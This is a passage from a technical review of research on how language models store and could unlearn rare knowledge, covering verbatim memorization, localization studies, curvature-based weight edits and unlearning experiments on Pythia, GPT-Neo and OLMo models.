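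None of these studies measures whether rare domains get less dedicated capacity than common ones. Zhou and colleagues include medicine, but they use the same number of documents for every group and don't relate the results to each domain's share of pretraining. Zhuo and colleagues count experts by subject without knowing the subjects' shares. OLMoE, one of the models Zhou and colleagues studied, has public training data, so researchers could sort it by subject, ablate the top neurons for dozens of subjects of different sizes, and compare how much performance drops on each subject with how much it drops on everything else.

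## Where rarely seen passages are stored

Passages allow a more specific test than rare words do. A researcher can give a model the beginning of a text from its training data, check whether it continues the text word for word, and look for the weights this ability depends on. Researchers call this ability *verbatim memorization*.

### Why a learner might memorize rare examples

*Does Learning Require Memorization?* (Feldman, 2019) gives a theoretical reason to memorize rare examples individually. Feldman models each class in a classification task as a mixture of subpopulations. Photographs classified as "bird", for example, include many species seen from many angles. A few subpopulations are common and a long tail are rare, so a large training set contains many subpopulations with only one example each.

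Suppose a set of 50,000 photographs includes a single shoebill. Learning its label will help with future photographs if shoebills appear in about one in 50,000 photographs overall, but will almost never help if they appear in one in a billion. One picture isn't enough to determine which rate is true, and the label can't be worked out from the other pictures. Since skipping the useful labels would reduce accuracy, the best policy is to memorize the useless ones as well.

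Feldman measures memorization of example *i* as

mem(*i*) = P(correct on *i* after training with *i*) − P(correct on *i* after training without *i*)

A learner that is right 95% of the time with the example and 10% of the time without it scores 0.85. In the simplest version of his model, he proves that

average error ≥ lowest possible error + *τ* · (expected number of single examples that the learner gets wrong)

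where *τ* is the expected frequency of a subpopulation that appeared exactly once. He works this out for *n* = 50,000 examples from 50,000 subpopulations, where the *i*-th most common has a frequency proportional to 1/*i*. Then *τ* is 0.47/*n* and about 17% of the examples are the only one of their kind. A learner that fitted none of them would make 7 to 8 percentage points more errors than the best learner.

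Feldman's theorem puts no limit on the learner's capacity, so it is compatible with Gu and colleagues' knapsack argument, in which a full network drops what helps least. But Feldman's argument is about memorizing labels, not the exact wording of texts, and it doesn't cover where in a network the memorized examples would be stored.

### Few neurons per memorized image

In *Can Neural Network Memorization Be Localized?*, Maini, Mozer and colleagues (2023) looked for the neurons responsible for individual examples in image classifiers. They gave 10% of the training images a random wrong label. A network can reproduce such a label only by memorizing it, because everything else it has learned supports a different label.

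For each of 1,000 mislabelled and 1,000 correctly labelled images, researchers searched for the neuron that mattered most to the network's answer on that image and least to its answers on others. (In most layers of these networks, a "neuron" was a whole channel, which detects one pattern across the image.) They set that neuron to zero and repeated the search until the answer changed. On average, they had to zero 5.1 neurons for mislabelled images and 15.7 for correctly labelled ones. Zeroing the neurons for a mislabelled image also reduced accuracy on the rest of the training set by less.

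The neurons were scattered over many layers, mostly the same ones for both kinds of image. In another experiment, the researchers reset one layer to its random starting weights and retrained it on only the correctly labelled images, with the other layers frozen. For most choices of layer, the network again gave nearly all the mislabelled images their wrong labels, even though that layer had been retrained without them. The other layers therefore held enough information to reproduce the wrong labels.

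The small number of neurons is weaker evidence of dedicated capacity than it may seem. Most of what the network has learned favours the true label of a mislabelled image, so a slight disturbance may be enough to make the network predict that label again. A correctly labelled image, by contrast, has many features that support its label. The count could therefore reflect how easily the memory is disrupted as well as how compactly the network stores it.

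The network saw each mislabelled image as often as any other image, so these images are atypical rather than infrequent, like the random strings that Ghosal and colleagues found easier to remove than natural stories. Maini and colleagues repeated their layer experiments on naturally atypical images with correct labels. The network still recognized these images after they retrained any single layer without them, so no one layer was essential for storing them.

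### Memorized paragraphs in a language model

In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) studied GPT-Neo 125M, a small model trained on the Pile, a public collection of English text and code. They gave it the first 50 tokens of 13,450 paragraphs and had it generate the next 50, choosing the most probable token each time. It reproduced all 50 of those next tokens for 442 paragraphs, and at most the first 10 of them for another 12,422.

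The researchers then calculated the gradient of the loss on both groups. For memorized paragraphs, the gradients were more concentrated in the lower layers, which process the text first. One attention head in a low layer stood out, and it attended mostly to the rarest tokens in a paragraph. The correlation between a token's frequency rank and the attention it received was −0.97. Stoehr and colleagues speculate that the model uses a paragraph's rare words as a signature to look up the rest. In one paragraph, replacing the word "email" with a random token shortened the correct continuation by 45 tokens.

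To check that they had found the right weights, the researchers trained the model to stop reproducing the memorized paragraphs while keeping its predictions on other paragraphs the same. Updating only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients removed more of the memorized text than updating all the weights, and disturbed other paragraphs less. Updating a random 0.1% did not work. Even with the selected weights, they found it hard to remove memorized paragraphs without affecting other text.

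This mechanism uses rare words, but it isn't evidence about rare passages. The paper's examples of memorized paragraphs include newsletter sign-up forms, a baseball trademark notice and code for web page menus. Websites repeat such text many times, and one paragraph in the full memorized set occurs 40,382 times in the Pile.

### Disagreement over the location

*Guess or Recall?* (2025) contrasts work that locates verbatim memory in early layers with a study by Menta, Agrawal and Agarwal (2025), who reduced verbatim memorization by switching off attention in the highest layers while preserving performance. If recall takes several steps, breaking any of them will stop it, so a successful ablation in some layers doesn't rule out a role for other layers.

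Chang, Thomason and Jia (2024) tested the localization methods. *Mitigating Memorization in LLMs using Activation Steering* (2025) describes the two benchmarks they built, one in which the true location of a memorized text is known and another that tests the methods under realistic conditions. The methods could find neurons that contributed to a memorized text, but these neurons were not specific to that text, because removing them often damaged the model's memory of other texts too.

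Memorized texts could still share neurons with one another but hardly any with ordinary text, an intermediate arrangement like the one Liu, Liu and Gore proposed for rare features.

### Injecting new passages into training

The studies above start from texts that a model has already memorized, so they can't control how often those texts appeared in training. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, controlled this by resuming the training of Pythia models from saved checkpoints. They trained the models in pairs on the same text from the Pile, but added new passages at fixed intervals for one model in each pair. The passages came from 100 documents published after the Pile's cutoff date.

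To test whether one exposure is enough for memorization, the researchers first trained a model with 6.9 billion parameters on a passage in one batch of 128 examples, then continued training it on other text. At best, the model could continue the passage correctly for about 12 tokens. Pythia's original batches contained 1,024 examples, which would weaken the effect of a single passage further. The researchers consider it extremely unlikely that a model of this size or smaller could memorize an arbitrary passage from one exposure.

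A text seen only once may still leave a trace too weak for exact recall. In *Memory Dial*, Zhang and Emami (2026) trained models with an extra loss term that pushes them to predict training text with high confidence. As they increased this term's weight, the loss fell on the endings of texts that occurred only once, although rare sequences remained harder to recall than frequent ones.

In their main comparison, Huang and colleagues showed each passage 40 times to a model with 160 million parameters and 20 times to one with 2.8 billion. The passages appeared once every 50,000 examples. The larger model recalled longer stretches despite half as many exposures, and later checkpoints of both models recalled more than earlier ones.

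These counts are not minimums, but a survey of the Pile gives a rough idea of how many repetitions memorization takes in ordinary pretraining. Of the sequences that the 6.9-billion-parameter model had memorized, 94% appeared at least once per 5 million examples, or at least about 20 times in the deduplicated Pile's roughly 98 million examples. The estimate is crude because the researchers searched for 16-token excerpts in a sample of 10 million examples, where that rate is only two matches. A short excerpt can also occur more often than the whole passage.

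They also shuffled the tokens of each passage to make atypical text with the same vocabulary. In nearly all comparisons, the models memorized less of the shuffled versions than of the originals, although both appeared equally often. In these experiments, familiar grammar and meaning helped memorization more than unusual word sequences did, though unusual sequences could in principle make a text more distinctive and so easier to retrieve.

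### How much of the memory uses shared weights

Huang and colleagues tested whether recall depends on special weights. They gave both models in a pair the same prompt, then copied internal values from the model that had memorized the passage into the one that had never seen it. The second model often produced the next memorized token, and sometimes the next two, but almost never the next four, and no single location carried the whole passage.

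They then measured how much of each layer's contribution the second model could reproduce with its own weights. For an MLP, they compared the rate at which the second model produced the memorized token in three cases. In all three, they copied in the values that bypass the MLP. They also copied in nothing else (*p*_none), the MLP's input (*p*_in) or its output (*p*_out). The fraction of the MLP's effect that did not require the first model's weights is

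*R* = (*p*_in − *p*_none) / (*p*_out − *p*_none)

Suppose the three rates are 10%, 34% and 50%. Then *R* is 24/40, or 0.6, so weights never trained on the passage could supply 60% of the effect.

*R* was above 0.5 for most MLP and attention layers in the 160-million-parameter model. It was about 0.3 in two MLPs and two attention layers near the bottom of the network, which the researchers think probably hold memorized content. The model that had never seen the passages predicted about a quarter of the memorized tokens correctly on its own, and the researchers left these tokens out of the calculation.

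Huang and colleagues conclude that verbatim memory is intertwined with general language ability and will be hard to remove separately. There is good evidence that the two are intertwined, since a model that has memorized a passage still uses its ordinary knowledge of English to produce much of it and so needs to store less. But the two models came from the same checkpoint and differed only in a short period of training, so most of their layers should work almost identically. In the layers where *R* was 0.3, about 70% of the effect depended on weights that had changed. The experiment doesn't show whether a developer could undo those changes without harming anything else.

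A separate test supports their doubts about removal. They used Stoehr and colleagues' method to update 0.1% of GPT-Neo's weights, then varied the prompts. With the original prompts, the altered model reproduced an average of 23 of the 50 memorized tokens. It reproduced 36 with prompts that started or ended at a different point in the passage, and 34 with reworded prompts. The scores for varied prompts use the best result from many variants, which raises them somewhat, but a single prompt clearly understated how much of the text the model could produce.

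### Why some rare passages survive

A model can reproduce some passages it saw only a few times, which is puzzling if other training text gradually erases memories. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (Eichin, Mondorf and colleagues, 2026) compares such passages with frequently repeated ones in Pythia models. It calls a memorized passage *recollected* if its exact continuation occurs up to five times in the training data, and *recited* if it occurs more often.

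Their method splits the change in a passage's loss at each update into contributions from the texts in the batch and from weight decay. Let *u* be the part of the update that comes from one of these, and let Φ be the gradient of the loss on the passage, averaged over the path from the old weights to the new ones. The contribution to the change in loss is

−‖Φ‖ · ‖*u*‖ · cos(Φ, *u*)

The length ‖Φ‖ is the passage's *sensitivity*, which is how strongly its loss changes when the weights move. The length ‖*u*‖ is the *update size*. The cosine is the *alignment*. It is 1 if the update moves the weights in the best direction for the passage, −1 if in the worst direction, and 0 if the update's direction is unrelated to the best one.

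For example, with a sensitivity of 2 and an update size of 0.05, an alignment of 0.3 lowers the loss on the passage by 0.03, and an alignment of −0.1 raises it by 0.01. If the alignment is zero, an update of any size leaves the loss unchanged.

Eichin and colleagues simulated one update at each of 33 checkpoints, using 1,024 examples from the Pile and the passages they were studying. They had to estimate part of the optimizer's state and leave out its momentum, which carries over earlier gradients. Because they did not reconstruct the original training run, the results show how a passage would affect the model at each stage, not how its copies in the training data actually affected it.

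The table shows the four groups of 32 passages in Pythia 1B. The model could not continue the control passages word for word. The alignment figures are rough averages over later training.

| Group | Copies | Alignment with own update | Alignment with other training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recited | More than 5 | 0.3 to 0.4 | Negative |
| Recollected | Up to 5 | 0.25 | Near zero |
| Repeated controls | More than 5 | 0.18 | Near zero |
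| Rare controls | Up to 5 | 0.18 | Near zero |

Training on a recited passage helps the model recall it more than training on a control passage does, but training on other text and weight decay continually weaken the memory, so recited passages need repetition. Recollected passages gain somewhat less from their own updates, but training on other text barely affects them on average. Eichin and colleagues infer that these memories lie in directions of weight space at right angles to the rest of training, so they don't need continual reinforcement.

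This explains how a rare passage could survive, but it isn't strong evidence that rare passages have weights of their own. Both control groups also had alignments near zero, even though the model hadn't memorized them. Two unrelated directions among a billion weights are nearly always almost at right angles, so we would expect a value near zero by default. The recited group is the unusual one. Two updates can also be at right angles overall while changing the same weights, just as two features can share neurons without overlapping in direction.

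### Which layers hold the memory

Both kinds of memorized passage were most sensitive to changes in the lower layers, where their alignment with their own updates was also highest. Among component types, this alignment was highest in the MLPs, at about twice the level of the control groups. It was also above the control level in the part of attention that determines which earlier tokens to use.

The erosion of recited passages came mainly from the lowest four layers, where recollected passages were much less affected. Rare and repeated passages therefore seem to differ more in how other text disturbs them than in which layers store them. The erosion also weakened as models grew from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, which may help explain why larger models memorize more.

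The numbers are averages over 32 passages per group, so passages within a group could vary a lot. One recollected passage might gain from other text while another loses, and the average would still be near zero.

### Separate storage or shared retrieval?

Eichin and colleagues then tested whether the weights they had identified were necessary for recall. They added up each weight's contribution to lowering the loss across all 64 memorized passages, selected the weights with the largest totals, and set them to zero in the final model. They left out the embeddings, the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers, because zeroing weights there damaged everything.

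Zeroing about 0.002% of the remaining weights in Pythia 1B (fewer than 20,000) stopped it from continuing any of the passages word for word. Loss on the control passages rose by less than 0.1, so the geometric mean probability of the correct next token stayed at least 90% as high as before. Similar ablations worked in models with up to 2.8 billion parameters.

One explanation is that the memorized passages occupy a small set of dedicated weights, about 300 per passage, scattered through the network and hardly used for ordinary text. Another is that the passages are stored more widely, and the ablation breaks a mechanism that all of them need for retrieval.

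The results fit shared retrieval better. Most of the ablated weights were in attention, although the passages' updates aligned most strongly in the MLPs. In models with up to 1 billion parameters, disabling a single attention head was nearly enough to stop the model from reciting the passages. Pythia 1B could then recite only five of the recited passages and one of the recollected ones, while its loss on control passages rose by about 0.25. It seems unlikely that one head could contain the wording of 64 unrelated texts but very little else. It more plausibly helps the model identify a passage from its beginning, much as Stoehr and colleagues suggested for the head they found.

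The timing also suggests that these weights are part of a general mechanism. The researchers could choose the weights using only checkpoints up to update 2,000, although they then had to zero ten times as many. By that point, Pythia had processed about 2% of the deduplicated Pile, so a passage with five copies had at most about a 10% chance of having appeared. Weights that matter for reciting the passages could therefore be identified before the model had trained on most of the rare ones. Later training could have stored the passages in the same weights, but a general mechanism that formed early is a simpler explanation.

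The evidence isn't conclusive. No single head was enough in models with 1.4 billion or more parameters, which Eichin and colleagues take as a sign that larger models have several copies of a more refined mechanism. The researchers also tested the ablation on the same passages they had used to choose the weights. A better test would choose the weights using half the passages and check whether ablating them makes the model lose the other half too. If it did, the passages would share a mechanism, but separate storage would be more likely if the model lost only the first half. To find weights specific to rare passages, the researchers would also have to choose them using only recollected passages and test the ablation on recited ones.

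Exact recall is also easy to break. If an ablation randomly made one token in ten wrong, the model would produce 32 tokens without an error for only about 3% of passages. When Eichin and colleagues tested the intact models, 10–20% of the texts on the published list of memorized passages already failed, probably because of small numerical differences between computers. An ablation could therefore stop word-for-word recall but leave most of a passage's wording and all of its facts in place.

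### How rare the recollected passages really are

The recollected group may also include passages that were less rare or easier to predict than their copy counts imply. Huang and colleagues examined the 6% of memorized sequences that fell below their frequency cutoff. About half followed a template whose variable parts were already in the prompt. Others were variants of common texts, such as Bible verses with different punctuation, or continued an obvious pattern, such as a list of numbers. In many cases, a checkpoint saved before the model saw the sequence could already produce it or something very close to it.

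Eichin and colleagues removed code and passages with repeated phrases, which should exclude many of these cases, but would not exclude a slightly altered quotation from a well-known legal rule. Their loss curves for recollected passages and controls had separated by about update 1,000, when Pythia had seen only about 1% of the corpus. A passage with five copies would have had about a 5% chance of appearing by then. The model must therefore have learned to predict most of these passages from other text, perhaps including near copies that an exact search misses.

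Even if all the counts are right, recollected passages are unusual. In a random sample of 1 million sequences, Pythia 6.9B had memorized about 9,000. If 6% of these fell below the frequency cutoff, only about one sequence in 2,000 was both memorized and apparently rare. Most rare passages resemble Eichin and colleagues' rare controls, which were in the model's training data but which it can't reproduce. A model could still learn a virus's host from several papers without being able to reproduce any of their sentences.

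## Whether rare facts use different weights from common ones

To recite a passage, a model has to produce a specific sequence of tokens. But a fact has no fixed wording, and a model may use it to answer a question, check a claim or infer something else. An ablation that stops the model from completing one sentence about a virus may therefore leave the fact available for other uses.

### Knowledge neurons

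The idea that single facts have their own neurons comes from viewing the MLP as a memory. Each neuron responds to some pattern in the text by adding its own vector to the MLP's output. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (Dai et al., 2022) proposed that a model expresses each fact through a small set of these neurons.

Later work suggests that the model also holds the fact outside such a set. *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) describes studies by Bayazit and colleagues (2024) and Chen and colleagues (2024) in which different sets of parameters appeared to encode the same knowledge. Ablating one set may therefore change little. Hase and colleagues (2023) found that locating a fact with causal tests is a poor guide to which weights to edit.

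A neuron that serves one rare fact is also hard to tell from one that does nothing. In *Knowledge Entropy Decay During Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) averaged the size of each neuron's value over 2,000 training examples at successive OLMo checkpoints. As pretraining went on, fewer neurons accounted for most of the activity. But a neuron with a value of 5 on one token in 10,000 and 0 on the rest averages only 0.0005, so a neuron dedicated to a rare fact would look inactive. When Kim and colleagues raised the activity of the quiet neurons, the model learned new facts better and forgot less. This suggests that many of those neurons had unused capacity, though some may have held rare knowledge.

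### Curvature for one text and for many

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, looked for directions in weight space instead of neurons. A direction here is a fixed combination of small changes to many weights. Near the end of training, moving the weights a distance *δ* along a direction raises the loss by roughly

½*cδ*²

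where *c* is the *curvature*. If *c* is large, even a small move does a lot of damage. If *c* is near zero, the loss is flat in that direction and the move does almost nothing.

Earlier research had linked memorization to high curvature, because small changes easily disrupt a model's exact recall of a text. This holds for individual texts, but when curvature is averaged over many texts, the directions used for memorization have lower curvature than the ones many texts share. In an invented example, half of all tokens depend on direction A, each with a curvature of 2, and one token in a million depends on direction B, with a curvature of 1,000. Averaged over all tokens, the curvature is 1 for A and 0.001 for B.

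| | Average curvature | Rise in average loss for *δ* = 0.1 | Rise on a token that uses the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction A | 1 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Direction B | 0.001 | 0.000005 | 5 |

If the loss on a token rises by 5 nats, the probability of the right token falls to less than 1% of its earlier value, but the average loss hardly changes. Bernstein, Goddard and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher information and the geometry of memorization in neural networks*, explain that this happens because examples reinforce each other in the directions they share, while a direction that only one example uses is diluted by the size of the dataset.

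If a fact accounts for a share *f* of the tokens and has its own direction, with curvature *c* on those tokens, that direction's average curvature over all tokens is *f* · *c*. Directions used only for rare facts should therefore look flat. A rare fact that depends on directions used by common text would not produce this flatness, because the common text keeps the average curvature of those directions high.

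### Removing the flat directions

A model's curvature involves every pair of weights, which is far too many numbers to calculate. Merullo and colleagues used an approximation that treats each weight matrix *W* separately. They ran about 20 million tokens through OLMo 2 and recorded two things: which combinations of inputs to the matrix are usually strong, and which combinations of outputs the loss is most sensitive to. This gives a set of input directions *v*ⱼ with strengths *μ*ⱼ and a set of output directions *u*ᵢ with sensitivities *λ*ᵢ. The part of the matrix that connects input direction *j* to output direction *i* has a size of

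*C*ᵢⱼ = *u*ᵢᵀ*Wv*ⱼ

and a curvature of approximately *λ*ᵢ*μ*ⱼ. The researchers kept the parts with the highest curvature until these made up 60% of the total, and set the rest to zero.

An edit that keeps 60% of the curvature can keep much less than 60% of the parts. For example, if two input directions have strengths 8 and 1 and two output directions have sensitivities 10 and 1, the four curvatures are the products 80, 10, 8 and 1. The first is 81% of the total, so the edit would delete the other three parts.

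In the 7-billion-parameter model, the researchers edited only the matrices that compute the neuron values, in three of the 32 layers. The calculation needs no list of memorized texts, although they used one to choose the layers and the 60% setting.

The table gives the main results. The first two rows test word-for-word recall and the others test correct answers.

| Test | Before | After | Share kept |
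|---|---|---|---|
| Memorized web text | 99.9% | 3.4% | 3% |
| Memorized quotations | 99.9% | 16.1% | 16% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 29.2% | 11.6% | 40% |
| Mathematical word problems | 67.5% | 44.7% | 66% |
| Facts from memory (PopQA) | 80.7% | 59.8% | 74% |
| Facts from memory (TriviaQA) | 78.0% | 64.8% | 83% |
| TriviaQA with a source text supplied | 76.0% | 72.0% | 95% |
| Evaluating true-or-false expressions | 76.4% | 81.2% | 106% |

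Much of the drop in TriviaQA performance seems to come from worse recall, since the edited model did nearly as well as the original when it could read the answer in a supplied text. The damage to arithmetic was similarly narrow. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote out the same steps as the original model but added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260.

The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. Loss on a general text collection rose by about 0.18, so the geometric mean probability of the right next token fell by about 17%. Some of the memorized text also remained. When the researchers changed where prompts started or ended, the average length of exact recall doubled from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens.

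### Flat directions are not just for rare text

Many of the memorized passages in the paper, such as Bible verses and lists of HTML tags, are common on the web. They can still depend on flat directions, because even 10,000 copies of a 100-token passage make up less than a millionth of OLMo 2's training tokens.

Atypical examples also depend on flat directions. Bernstein and colleagues trained an image classifier on ordinary photographs plus 500 images of random noise with random labels, and calculated each layer's curvature without the approximation for large matrices. When they kept only the 45 or so most curved directions in the first layer, accuracy on photographs stayed near its maximum, but the network got fewer than 30% of the noise images right. Each noise image appeared in training as often as each photograph, so the noise images were atypical rather than infrequent.

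In the last layer, the same edit harmed performance on both kinds of image together. The result also depended on which images the researchers used to measure curvature. In another experiment, they mislabelled 10% of the photographs. In one late layer, the edit separated memorized labels from real knowledge more cleanly when they measured curvature only on correctly labelled images. A developer applying the method to rare facts would have to choose the text for measuring curvature with similar care.

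Even in a language model, the division is a matter of degree. In one layer of OLMo 2, memorized text activated the flattest half of the input directions only 23% more strongly than other text did, and both kinds of text used directions from the whole range.

### Largest cities and company chief executives

The most direct evidence on rare facts comes from the Relations test, which covers 26 kinds of fact, such as the capital of a country. Overall, the edited model kept 86% of its original accuracy. Merullo and colleagues report that accuracy on countries' largest cities and bands' lead singers changed by at most a few points, but accuracy on companies' chief executives fell by 78% relative to the unedited model. More generally, accuracy fell much more on the kinds of fact they rank as rarest than on those they rank as most common.

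If frequency explains this, the network stores common and rare facts differently, with common facts depending mainly on weight directions that much other text also uses and rare facts depending more on directions that little else uses. However, the ranking is not a count of how often each fact appears.

It comes from Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, who studied how earlier OLMo models and GPT-J turn the subject of a fact into its object. For some relations, one formula approximates the whole calculation for nearly every subject:

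*o* ≈ *Ws* + *b*

Here *s* is the model's internal vector for the subject, such as France, and *o* is the vector from which it predicts the object, such as Paris. The same *W* and *b* work for Germany and Japan. To test a formula, the researchers used it to change a subject's vector so that the model should give a different answer, then counted how often the model did.

The formulas worked best for relations whose subjects and objects often appear together, with a correlation of 0.82 between a formula's score and the number of joint appearances. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo, the formula worked more than 90% of the time once the average pair had appeared together about 1,000 times. The 1-billion-parameter model needed about 4,000. These thresholds held at any stage of training.

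A relation's rank is related to its frequency, but it measures how regular the model's calculation is. Also, the edited model was OLMo 2, which was trained on different data.

### Frequency or type of relation?

The regularity itself could explain why the edit spares some relations. If the model uses one calculation for every country's largest city, each of those facts helps keep the curvature of the shared weights high. If it has to store each company's chief executive separately, the weights for one company get no added curvature from facts about the others.

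The size of the measuring sample makes this explanation more plausible. The sample was about 200,000 times smaller than OLMo 2's pretraining corpus. If it resembled the corpus, a fact would have to occur about 200,000 times in pretraining to appear in the sample once on average. Facts with 50 or 5,000 mentions would usually be missing from it, so any protection they have from the edit must come from directions they share with other text.

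Frequency and regularity may also work together. If a relation appears often, the model could form a shared calculation for it, which then protects all its facts, including rare ones. The model should then keep the largest city of a small, seldom-mentioned country. If each fact's own frequency matters most, the model should lose that fact along with the names of chief executives.

The facts about lead singers give some support to the frequency explanation. Like the facts about chief executives, they link individual people to organizations, and general knowledge doesn't reveal who sings in which band, yet the model kept them. The comparison isn't exact, because naming a singer's band may be easier for the model than naming a company's chief executive.

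A third possibility is that the model had lower confidence in its answers about the chief executives before the edit. Suppose it gives the right executive a probability of 40% and the next candidate 35%, while it gives the right city 90% and the next candidate 5%. An edit that lowers the score of each right answer by 0.5 multiplies its odds relative to the next candidate by about 0.61. The model then gets the executive wrong and the city right, although the edit lowered both scores equally. A large drop in accuracy can therefore result from either weak memory or separate storage.

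Rarity probably makes a fact more likely to depend on flat directions, since the curvature argument predicts this and the ranking broadly agrees. But the published comparison can't show how much of the 78% is due to rarity, because Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues compare relations with one another and don't report results for common and rare facts within a relation. Researchers could use OLMo's training data to count how often each company appears with its chief executive, match common and rare companies by the model's confidence before the edit, and check which names the model gets wrong afterward.

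Even a clear result would not mean that each rare fact has dedicated capacity, because the edit removes passages, facts and arithmetic together. A developer who used it to remove virology knowledge would also damage the model's memory for company executives and its ability to add. To remove only virology, the developer would need to know which flat directions belong to it, and Bernstein and colleagues stress that this type of edit can't target chosen examples.

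### One fact in several tasks

Elhelo and colleagues looked for weights specific to single facts and found that the result depends on how the model is asked about a fact. They tested facts in several formats, which they call tasks: open questions, fill-in-the-blank, multiple choice, choosing the wrong answer, true or false, and questions that combine two facts.

For each fact and task, the researchers trained a *mask*, a list of ones and zeros that switches individual MLP neurons and attention heads on or off. The training rewarded small sets of components that were necessary and specific, as in other ablation tests, but for a single fact in a single task. Switching off a set should hardly affect other facts in the same task or the same fact in other tasks. The sets also had to be *sufficient*. When the researchers replaced "France" in the prompt with meaningless letters, copying in the set's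 values from the original prompt had to restore the answer.

They found such sets of neurons in four models with 7 billion to 27 billion parameters. In OLMo 2 7B, switching off the set for a country's official language lowered accuracy on the targeted fact and task by 29–89%, depending on the task. Accuracy on the same fact in other tasks, and on other countries in the same task, changed by no more than 8%. The researchers normally prevented sets for different tasks from overlapping, but when they allowed it, two sets for the same fact still shared only about 5% of their neurons.

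The masks worked on question wordings the researchers had held back, so they weren't just fitted to particular prompts. But they don't prove that the selected neurons store the fact. A network with hundreds of thousands of neurons has a vast number of possible sets of neurons, and the training searched for one that would disrupt a single answer and little else. The specificity test used other facts of the same kind, so it doesn't show what happens to ordinary text or to most other facts about France. Elhelo and colleagues note that they did not count how many different sets could serve the same fact and task.

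A separate experiment supports the idea that storage depends partly on the task. The researchers followed 230 facts through 105 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B. If the model stored each fact in one place, it should be able to use a fact learned in one task in any other task at which it was competent. It failed to do so by the expected checkpoint in 48% of the 1,031 testable cases. Some of these failures may reflect poor skill at the task, because the model counted as competent if it reliably answered only a quarter of the facts.

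In the final version of Olmo 3 7B, differences between facts that held across all tasks explained 35% of the variation in the log probability of the right answer, while differences that changed from task to task explained 23%. We would expect this if the model used some of the same knowledge of a fact in different tasks.

### Why deleting one set of neurons may not delete the fact

Deleting the neurons a model uses for multiple-choice questions about a virus may leave it able to describe the virus correctly in an essay, as Zhou and colleagues' results for mixture-of-experts models also suggested. Reasoning can also help the model recover a fact. In Gemma 2 9B, switching off the set of neurons for a landmark's country lowered accuracy by 20–72% when the model answered immediately, but by 12–30% when it first wrote out its reasoning. The reasoning seems to draw on sets for other tasks. When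 the researchers instead switched off whichever other task's set reduced accuracy most, accuracy fell by at most 8% for immediate answers but by 11–31% for answers after reasoning.

To delete a fact this way, a developer would have to find the components for every important use of it. The published ablations switch off the components for one task at a time, so they don't show whether switching off the components for every task would delete the fact. Training the masks that find these components also took about five hours per fact on a large processor. At that rate, a domain with 100,000 facts would take 500,000 hours, even without testing for tasks beyond the ones in the study.

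Elhelo and colleagues don't compare common and rare facts. They trained masks only for facts that the model already answered reliably in every task, which favours well-known ones such as capitals and official languages. If a model needs separate exposures to learn a fact for each use, it may have stored a rare fact, such as a laboratory detail from three papers, for only one or two uses. In a possible parallel, Yihong Liu and colleagues (2025) found that OLMo's recall of a fact in different languages depended largely on the fact's frequency and less on transfer from other languages. A developer would have fewer sets of neurons to find for a fact stored for fewer uses, but those neurons might be harder to locate, since the model would answer fewer of the questions that researchers use to search for them.

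## Whether rare knowledge is easier to remove after training

*Unlearning* means changing a trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge and keeps the rest. Developers usually try to do this by continuing to train the model with an objective that penalizes the unwanted knowledge. The gradient determines which weights change, so developers don't first need to find the neurons that hold the knowledge.

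### The unlearning objective

The developer prepares a *forget set* of examples to remove and a *retain set* of examples to keep. Training then minimizes

*L* = (average forget loss on the forget set) + *α* · (average retain loss on the retain set)

The retain loss is usually the ordinary training loss, and *α* sets its weight. *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach, 2025) compared three forget losses. In the table, *p* is the probability the model gives the whole answer, *n* is the answer's length in tokens, and *β* and *γ* are adjustable settings.

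| Method | Forget loss | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | ln *p* | Lowers *p* without limit |
| SimNPO | −(2/*β*) ln σ(−(*β*/*n*) ln *p* − *γ*) | Lowers *p*, but pushes less as *p* falls |
| Refusal training | −ln(probability of "I don't know") | Teaches a stock reply |

Gradient ascent can always lower its loss further by making the answer less likely, so only the retain loss keeps it from ruining the model. The researchers found that an *α* of 20 or 25 worked well in their smaller models. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the settings they tried caused collapse more often than clean forgetting.

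### Biographies that appear ten times as often

Krishnan and colleagues suspected that frequent facts would be harder to unlearn. To test this, they trained GPT-2 models with 20 million to 210 million parameters from scratch on biographies of 10,000 invented people. One sixth of the people formed a frequent group, whose biographies appeared ten times as often as the others, in varied wording. Another sixth formed a rare group.

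The models also trained on questions and answers about half of the people, but none about the frequent or rare group. By the end of training, they could complete biographies almost perfectly and answer about 80% of the questions about those two groups.

The researchers then trained the models to unlearn one attribute, such as the employer, for one group at a time, using only questions and answers and no biographies. In the 20-million-parameter model, the score on the targeted questions fell below 20% for both groups. But when prompted with the beginning of a biography, the model still gave the correct employer about 20 percentage points more often for the frequent group than for the rare one. The pattern held for the larger models and for SimNPO.

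Even the rare biographies appeared at least 100 times each, because training passed over the data 100 times. The experiment compares well-learned facts with very well-learned ones, and doesn't cover facts the model has barely learned.

The result also doesn't show that the network stores the two groups in different places, because weaker memory of the rare facts could explain the difference on its own, as with the company chief executives. Suppose the model gives the right employer a probability of 99% for a rare person and 99.99% for a frequent one, and unlearning divides the odds of every right answer by 400. The probabilities fall to about 20% and 96%. The model loses only the rare facts, even though both groups looked almost perfect beforehand and unlearning damaged them equally.

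### Real facts in OLMo

Krishnan and colleagues repeated the test on an instruction-tuned version of OLMo 7B. They counted how often the two parts of a fact, such as a country and its capital, occurred within 200 tokens of each other in the model's pretraining corpus. They sorted the facts into three groups by this count, trained the model to unlearn either the rarest or the most common group, and used the middle group as the retain set.

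| Facts | Median count, rare group | Median count, common group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitals of countries | 4,897 | 1,749,344 | 357 |
| Answers to varied Wikipedia questions | 226 | 185,913 | 823 |
| Authors of books | 124 | 21,362 | 172 |

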